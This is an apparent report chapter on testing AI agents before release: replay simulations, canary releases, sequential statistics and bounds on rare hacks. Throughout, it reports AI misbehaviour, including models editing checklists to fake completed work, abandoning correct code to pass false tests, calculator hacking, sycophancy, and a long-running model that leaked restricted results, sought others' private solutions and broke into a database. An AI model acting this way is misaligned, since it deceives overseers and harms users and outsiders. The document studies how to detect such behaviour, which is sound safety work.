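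*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise a system for choosing a different but equally good path. It recommends treating these scores as proxy evidence and testing both on real recordings and in surroundings that react to the system. The support company could run a reactive test by having a language model play the customer, but the result would depend on how well the model imitates people who are about to give up.

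### Hacks that arise through feedback

A model can also start to hack because of the feedback it gets while working. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*. Training is over and the model's weights stay fixed, but the model adapts to the results of its earlier attempts. *LCO* (2026) defines it for agents by comparing the first step of a run with a later step t. In-context reward hacking has occurred if

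R_h(t) > R_h(1) and R_s(t) < R_s(1),

where R_h is a rating of how helpful the run has been so far and R_s a rating of how safe. The definition needs at least two steps, so a test that replays one response at a time can't contain a case of it.

The first demonstrations date from 2024. Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model revise tweets repeatedly to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment and adds another, in which GPT-3.5 played both the author and the judge of a college application essay. Over five rounds of editing, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the humans'.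 The inflated scores therefore came from the loop rather than from the essays themselves. GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser degree.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with only clean runs sometimes cheated once it could retry after feedback. In one task, a model could edit a checklist to make it look as if it had completed research work that it hadn't done. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed it its low score, asked it to reflect, and let it try again within the same conversation, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs. The rate for other models was as high as 97%.

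A developer with only the 10,000 clean attempts would have calculated an upper bound on the cheating rate of about 3 in 10,000. That bound would have been correct for single attempts, but the 2% rate for a model that sees its score is about 67 times higher. The 2% rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, because cheating was the only way to get a high score on these tasks.

Newer models still have the problem in some form. Chen and colleagues gave models false test results for correct programs, and found that both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy the false test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 4% cheated when they could see a record of only their teammates' honest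 work, and 94% cheated when the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in either situation, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see the accepted cheat.

A shadow run resembles the record of honest work, because the new agent reads ticket histories written by the old agent, which never used the discouraging message. After release, the histories will gradually fill with tickets the new agent closed, including those it closed by discouraging the customer. Whether the agent would imitate them is hard to predict. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems, and the effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes (39% cheated, against 32% without the earlier exposure). The company can test for imitation with little effort by inserting a few successful discouraging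 messages into recorded histories, replaying them, and counting how often the agent writes another.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has measured how far replay misleads by using replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then counting how often it did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

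The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and the candidate model replies to each one with the earlier part of the conversation as context. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers write grading instructions for any that matter. They then freeze the instructions, and a grading model counts every known kind. The rate in the simulation is the forecast. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations, so the two counts are comparable. However, both counts will miss a hack that the grader can't recognise, and the forecast will still look accurate.

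The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. (They later corrected some errors in the comparison figures.) A few of those forecasts show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

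| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation came within 5% of the new model's rate of misstatements about tools, even though that rate had more than tripled from the previous model. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast over all releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

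A developer may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

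One category accounts for part of the gap between the simulation's 92% and the baseline's 54%. Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where neither the old nor the new model ever failed the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against the baseline's 7 of 10. The lead is also narrower, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27, when the smaller changes in all nine content categories are included.

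The simulation had more difficulty beating a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The developer learns which categories have changed only after the release, when the forecast is no longer needed. However, the simple forecast is no help with kinds of misbehaviour that the previous model never showed, so the developer depends on the audit for those.

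### Calculator hacking

OpenAI found only one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during these releases, a reward hack the researchers call *calculator hacking*. GPT-5.1 would use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The audit flagged this behaviour when the researchers later ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so it would have caught the problem before any user did.

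This is encouraging because nobody had to think of calculator hacking in advance. But it is a single case, found in retrospect, and an easy one, since OpenAI describes calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the case limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

Calculator hacking also produced the study's worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by only a factor of three. At the simulated rate, a replay of 100,000 conversations has an 18% chance of containing no calculator hacking. Even with a perfect grader, a developer could have seen no cases in a replay of that size and then released a model with the real rate of 35.2.

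The researchers separated two sources of error. To measure the error from the simulated environment, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the environment. To measure the error from using older traffic, they compared those replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

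They suspect that the main cause was software for running the model that differed from what ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this. Replays can therefore mislead even when the conversations are real, because the model behaved differently once something around it had changed. The support company could run the same check that revealed this. Before it trusts a replay of the new agent, it can replay the old agent on the old agent's own tickets and see whether the replay reproduces the known rates.

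### Simulated tools

Tools whose results depend on the outside world remain a problem even with better software. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests to other computers. The developer can't restore all the systems involved to their earlier state. It also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test was meant to predict.

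Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of tasks that OpenAI employees had done with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and simulated how GPT-5.5 would have continued them. To make the simulated tool results realistic, they gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

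The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might spot differences that this one missed. Comparing simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a more direct check. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

The original record helps the simulator most when the new model makes the same calls as the old one, and Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new model makes different calls. This limitation will be hard to fix. An unfamiliar hack may well begin with a call that isn't in the record, so the simulator may have the least information in the cases the developer most wants to see.

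### How rare a hack replay can find

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. For three of the four releases, the sample was about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average. Doubling the computing power only halves the lowest rate the experiments can measure. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and OpenAI recommends adversarial tests and targeted analysis for such rare risks.

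The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet, since one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect any new kind with at least ten cases in a sample of about 700,000. A kind that occurs 20 times on average in such a sample has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That puts the threshold at 20 in 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000, and they found nothing new above it. Calculator hacking is the only example they have to support the assumption that ten cases are always enough.

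Outsiders can run a weaker version of this simulation without private data. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this as a way for governments and independent researchers to check models under more realistic conditions. Nobody has tested whether the method works for agents.

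The support agent's discouraging message, at one in 20,000 tickets, is common enough for either threshold. If the company replays a million old tickets in a faithful environment, it should get about 50 examples, and someone auditing groups of similar replies might well notice them. The company would then have the text of the messages and an estimate of how often the agent writes them, but it still wouldn't know how many customers would give up after reading one. OpenAI's method has the same limit, since it simulates a single reply and stops before the user responds. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not improve OpenAI's forecasts, but the graders in that study judged what the model wrote, while a hack that works by keeping customers away depends on what customers do after reading the reply.

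## Canary releases and limited pilots

In a canary release, unlike shadow mode or replay, customers act on the new agent's replies, so a hack can do harm and leave traces. Whether anyone notices depends on what the company measures and on how common the hack is.

### How a canary comparison works

The company randomly selects 1% of its customers and sends their tickets to the new agent. Everyone else stays with the old agent and forms the *control group*. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter on releasing changes to large online services, treats this as a form of A/B test, the randomised comparison websites use to choose between two versions of a page.

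Assignment has to be random so that the agent is the only systematic difference between the groups. If the new agent took only the night shift, the company couldn't separate the agent's effect from the habits of people who write to customer support at night. Comparing this month with last month is also risky because, as Google warns, time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric.

It is better to select customers for the pilot than individual tickets. Suppose the new agent discourages a customer from reopening her ticket, and two weeks later she opens a new one about the same router. If the company assigns each ticket separately, the old agent will probably get the second one, and her complaint will count against the control group. Google describes a similar carryover between two consecutive requests from one user.

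Next the company chooses its metrics. Google recommends a dozen at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and calculated separately for each group. In its example, a new version fails 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and the fault is easy to miss. For the support agent, the metrics might include complaints, refunds and requests to speak to a person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, also suggests watching for abnormal patterns of tool calls. The canary must last long enough to produce results on the chosen metrics. The support agent's proxy takes seven days to score a ticket, so a two-day canary would produce no final scores.

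Each metric needs an alarm threshold. If the threshold is too strict, harmless releases set off alarms and operators learn to ignore them, but if it is too loose, bad releases get through. When an alarm turns out to be real, the company *rolls back*, returning the canary customers to the old agent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what will stop the canary and who has the authority to stop it. It also recommends preventing the agent from changing itself during the canary, since the company would otherwise be monitoring a different agent from the one it had tested.

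A rollback can't unsend a message or recover a refund that an agent has already issued. Limiting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but an agent that acts also needs limits on its permissions, such as a cap on refunds.

Canary releases are useful against ordinary faults. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. It is less clear how well this applies to AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on canaries concerns software judged on engagement or system metrics, and that few researchers have formally studied releases of models whose input data are shifting.

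### Checking the results every morning

Suppose the company checks the canary's results every morning and will roll back if the new agent is significantly worse. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. That 5% limit on false alarms holds only for a single check planned in advance, and every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that repeated checks can more than double the rate of false alarms in a test with 10,000 observations. If the company keeps checking indefinitely and rolls back at the first significant result, it is certain to roll back eventually, even if the new agent is as good as the old one.

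In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) saw developers at Netflix do this with real canaries. The researchers simulated 100 canaries with two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations. A *sequential test*, which allows for repeated looks, raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated surveys tested after every ten respondents.

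The sequential test that Johari and colleagues use keeps a running ratio,

Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) / f₀(data)] dH(θ).

The numerator is the probability of the first n observations if the versions differ by θ, and the denominator is their probability if there is no difference. The integral averages this ratio over a range of possible differences, weighted by H. This average starts at 1, and if the versions are the same, its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can check the average as often as it likes, and it raises the alarm when the average reaches 20.

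Lindon and colleagues use a different sequential test that detects large faults quickly. In one Netflix canary, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were slower to start. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The previous method would have taken half an hour or more.

These methods mainly protect developers from false alarms, but a company worried about hacks should be more concerned about passing a bad agent. Lindon and colleagues provide a rule for passing. The developer specifies a difference too small to matter and ends the canary once they can conclude from the data, at the chosen confidence, that any real difference is smaller than that. A hack in one ticket out of 20,000 would make a difference smaller than any tolerance the company could practically test.

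### How many tickets it takes

Suppose, this time, that customers reopen 5% of the old agent's tickets, and the company wants to notice if the new agent raises this to 5.5%. The usual procedure is to choose the smallest change worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, called the test's *power*. For 80% power and a single look at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

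tickets, where p₁ and p₂ are the two reopening rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Change in reopening rate | Tickets needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5% to 5.05% | 3 million |
| 5% to 5.005% | 300 million |

Detecting a change one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many tickets, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The last row shows a shift of 1 in 20,000, the most that the support agent's hack can cause. Detecting it would take 300 million tickets for the new agent and another 300 million for the control group. The company handles a million tickets a month, so the new agent's tickets alone would take 25 years. By then the new agent would have sent its discouraging message about 15,000 times.

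The number is so large because the hack's effect is small compared with chance variation. At a rate of 5%, customers would reopen about 5,000 of the pilot's 100,000 tickets, give or take about 70 by chance, and the hack would change that total by about 5.

The company can make the control group much larger than the canary, because the old agent is handling those customers anyway. The canary then needs about 16,500 tickets instead of 31,000 to detect a rise to 5.5%, and the planned canary of 10,000 would then have roughly a 59% chance of detecting it. Detecting the hack would still take about 150 million tickets.

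Another problem with this metric is that the discouraging message stops customers from reopening tickets, so the reopening rate falls and the dashboard shows an improvement. To have an 80% chance of noticing a suspicious fall, the company would need the agent to hack in about one canary ticket in 170, or one pilot ticket in 500. (The pilot figure is optimistic, since it treats tickets from the same firm as unrelated.) If the company phoned customers to ask whether their problems were solved, the hack would make the results worse instead of better, but a hack that affects one ticket in 20,000 would still move the average by no more than 1 in 20,000.

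Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions rather than averages, because two versions of Netflix's software can have the same average delay while one makes a few viewers wait much longer. This catches more kinds of fault, but rare faults still require very large samples. Their test depends on the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions, and a hack that affects one ticket in 20,000 can create a gap of at most 1 in 20,000. By their formula for a single look at the data, measuring the gap that precisely would take about 3.5 billion tickets per group.

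Counting specific events works much better than comparing averages. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for canaries that compare how often each version logs an event, such as an error. The old agent never sends the discouraging message, so even one confirmed example from the new agent is informative. A sample of about 32,000 tickets has an 80% chance of containing at least one, and is roughly one ten-thousandth the size needed to compare averages. However, no software logs "discouraged a customer" as an event, so somebody has to read the message, suspect it and find out what the customer did next. Averages can reveal common hacks, but the company has to find rare ones case by case.

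A limited pilot suits this kind of search better than a canary spread thinly over every firm, because the support managers at the twenty pilot firms see the agent's work every day and know their customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists finding unanticipated questions and user behaviour among the advantages of limited rollouts, and it recommends setting the stopping criteria beforehand. The company gives up some statistical precision, because the twenty firms may differ from the other 180 for reasons unrelated to the agent.

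### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A large test can still mislead if its metrics have the same flaw as the proxy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

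Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. The results were favourable. But thumbs ratings had also been part of the training reward, so good ratings in the test could mean only that training had raised them, and couldn't establish that higher ratings still went with better help.

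OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, though none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt that night. OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

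The behaviour wasn't rare, so the test didn't fail because too few users encountered it. Running the same test on more users, with the same metrics, would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good, and planned an extra test phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

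### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse in August and early September 2025. The bugs are a useful comparison with hacks because no training process had selected them for scoring well on a metric, and the company's checks still missed them.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the servers shared work made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two bugs appeared in late August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

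Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try changes out, and deploys to small canary groups first. It says these checks were not enough for several reasons. Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations missed the problems users reported. The evaluations were also noisy, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

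Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Detailed reports from users then helped it isolate the bugs.

At 0.8%, the first bug was 160 times as common as the support agent's hack. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions, so some people had a much worse experience than the overall rate suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve real users.

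### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI had more success with a limited internal release, which it monitored. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the task. During an internal evaluation, it published a result that it had been instructed to share only inside the company. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, which would have been a reward hack if the aim was for the model to solve the problem itself. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve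 the outcome. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also gave users more information about what the model was doing, and built a monitor that follows an entire task and can pause it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

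This is good evidence that limited use can expose behaviour that fixed tests miss. It is weaker evidence of how often the model misbehaves, because OpenAI reports neither the number of tasks nor the number of incidents. The weeks without a serious incident are harder to interpret, both because those numbers are missing and because OpenAI had used the earlier incidents to repair the system.

The release also affected people outside OpenAI, which shows that a system can still harm people who aren't among its permitted users. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but participants in a public programming contest had already used it in their entries. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which models taking an internal test broke into a database belonging to another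 company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. It therefore recommends limited releases, with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The model is a strong example because its persistence was new, and a test written for models that stop after a few attempts has little chance of showing what a model will do on its fiftieth attempt.

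OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the argument more generally. If AI improves gradually, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment* and adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

Critics worry that this puts the burden of proof on those who want to delay a release. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the document favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, developers could continue after a pilot that found no problems, even if the pilot had little chance of finding any.

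A pilot that finds a failure is better evidence than one that finds none. Suppose the support company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent sends the discouraging message once in 20,000 tickets, and a 50% chance that it never does. The company also thinks its monitoring is equally likely to detect every such message or none of them. If the 100,000-ticket pilot finds one confirmed message, the company knows that the agent hacks and that the monitoring can detect it. If the pilot finds none, the probability that the agent hacks falls only from 50% to about 33%, because monitoring that can't detect the messages would also have found none.

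The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model fit this reasoning, because they gave OpenAI definite evidence of some failures but not of how many others it missed. Models had mostly escaped their restrictions in order to report finished work, which made the escapes easy to notice. In a post on the incidents, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out that models might also escape for other reasons without anyone learning about it. He praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened, but argues that iterative deployment works only if developers use it to find the underlying problem. If they only patch the symptoms, he expects the problem to return in more capable models.

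In an earlier post, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with precautions, but questions the assumption that progress will be gradual. A sudden change in ability could make safeguards fail just when failures become more dangerous, and experience with the previous model would give little warning. He therefore thinks developers must use iterative deployment partly to work out when to stop.

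OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It says OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

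## How much a run without failures says about rare hacks

After a stage with no detected hacks, a company needs to know which hack rates that result makes unlikely before it widens the release. For now, suppose that the company recognises every hack and that each ticket independently has the same chance p of containing one.

### From a clean run to an upper bound

A single ticket is clean with probability 1 − p, so n tickets are all clean with probability

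P(clean run) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation is good when p is small. The product np is the average number of hacks in the stage. At the agent's real rate of one hack per 20,000 tickets, np is 0.5 for the canary, which gives the 61% chance of a clean run mentioned earlier. For the pilot, np is 5, and the chance of a clean run is 0.7%.

The company doesn't know p, so it has to work backwards and find the rates at which a clean run would be surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

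p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The approximation 3/n is called the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean tickets | Upper bound on the hack rate | Hacks a month this allows at full scale | Chance that the real hack stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
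| 10,000 (canary) | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 61% |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 100,000 (pilot) | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.7% |

A canary with no hacks is therefore consistent with up to 300 hacks a month at full scale, six times the real number. Excluding the real rate takes about 60,000 tickets without a hack, and excluding a rate one-tenth as high would take 600,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so excluding a failure rate of one in 1,000, the standard example from software engineering, takes about 4,600 failure-free demands.

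The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound on the failure rate for short runs. After 20 clean tickets, it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, Kaur's exact bound is 0.57%, and the rule gives 0.58%.

If the stage contains k hacks instead of none, the exact bound is the rate at which k or fewer hacks would have a 5% chance:

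Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tickets out of n. In a long run the bound is about 4.7/n after one hack and 6.3/n after two. One hack in the canary would raise the upper bound from 300 a month to about 470. Five hacks in the pilot, the average number at the real rate, would give an estimate of 50 a month and an upper bound of about 105.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% describes the test. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean run would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Suppose 100 companies each run a 10,000-ticket canary, and their agents all hack at a true rate of 4 in 10,000 tickets. About two of the canaries will be clean, and those companies will report with 95%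 confidence that their rate is below 3 in 10,000, even though it is 4 in 10,000.

Outsiders can calculate a bound only if the developer publishes the counts. Kaur looked for them in nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is loosening its supervision of a medical AI as the AI treats more patients, so the rule of three applies directly to the state's plan. Patients of the start-up Nolla Health photograph their faces and enter their medical history in an app. The app chooses one of eight creams, gels or similar treatments and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months of relief from some state rules and specifies that this is not an endorsement.

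The pilot of AI acne prescriptions began on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the AI can send it. The AI then treats another 400 patients without waiting for approval, and the physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

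Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the reviewers find no serious mistakes. After 100 patients, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes is about one in 34. After 500, it is one in 167. If the app made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of there being none would be 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in the first 500. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviewed patients. If physicians check only the required tenth after the 500th patient, the app will have to treat another 25,000 people to reach that number.

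Whether 500 patients are enough depends on what can go wrong. HealthDay reports that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A bound of 0.6% is reassuring for dry skin, but much less so for a rare and dangerous mistake such as treating a skin cancer as acne.

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company had tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If those cases contained no serious mistakes and resembled Utah's patients, they would put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious mistakes, about a hundred times lower than the bound the first 100 patients can give. Most of the confidence about rare mistakes would then come from the earlier testing. The first 100 patients are more useful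 for finding common faults that appear only in live use, like the file format change that broke the kidney model.

In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. About three months after launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The update doesn't give the number of renewals, so readers can't use it to calculate an upper bound on the rate of such incidents. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point, and the Office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

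### Deciding between two rates

Sometimes a company wants to choose between two possible rates, for instance to find out whether a new version hacks half as often as the old one. Kaur does this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither. For a clean run the ratio is

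Λ₀ = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]ⁿ.

Kaur's example compares harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 in a test of 520 prompts. A run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then give the higher one a 44% chance, down from 50%, so a clean run barely separates them. With exactly one failure, the ratio is 1.54 and the chance of the higher rate rises from 50% to 61%, a larger change than a clean run produces.

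The reverse is true at higher rates. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the test should contain about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. A clean result is unlikely at either rate, but it favours the lower one by about 14 to 1. Even a single failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because we would expect several at the higher rate.

The rate at which a clean run and a single failure are equally informative follows from a short calculation. Let p be the higher rate and rp the lower one. A clean run shifts the logarithm of the odds by about np(1 − r) towards the lower rate. One failure shifts it by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r) towards the higher rate. These are equal when

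p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

For 520 prompts and a halved rate, the crossing point is 0.00133, or about one failure in 750 prompts. One failure is more informative than a run without failures below that rate, and less informative above it. A longer test lowers the crossing point, so runs without failures become informative about rarer behaviour.

For the 10,000-ticket canary, the crossing point is about one in 14,400. Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent hacks once in 20,000 tickets or once in 40,000. A clean canary has a ratio of 0.78, which is about as uninformative as the result in Kaur's example. A clean pilot has a ratio of 0.08, which favours the lower rate by 12 to 1. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, but about 46,000 when it is one in 10,000. When the higher rate is one in 20,000, it takes about 92,000,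 so the pilot is just long enough to shift the odds that far.

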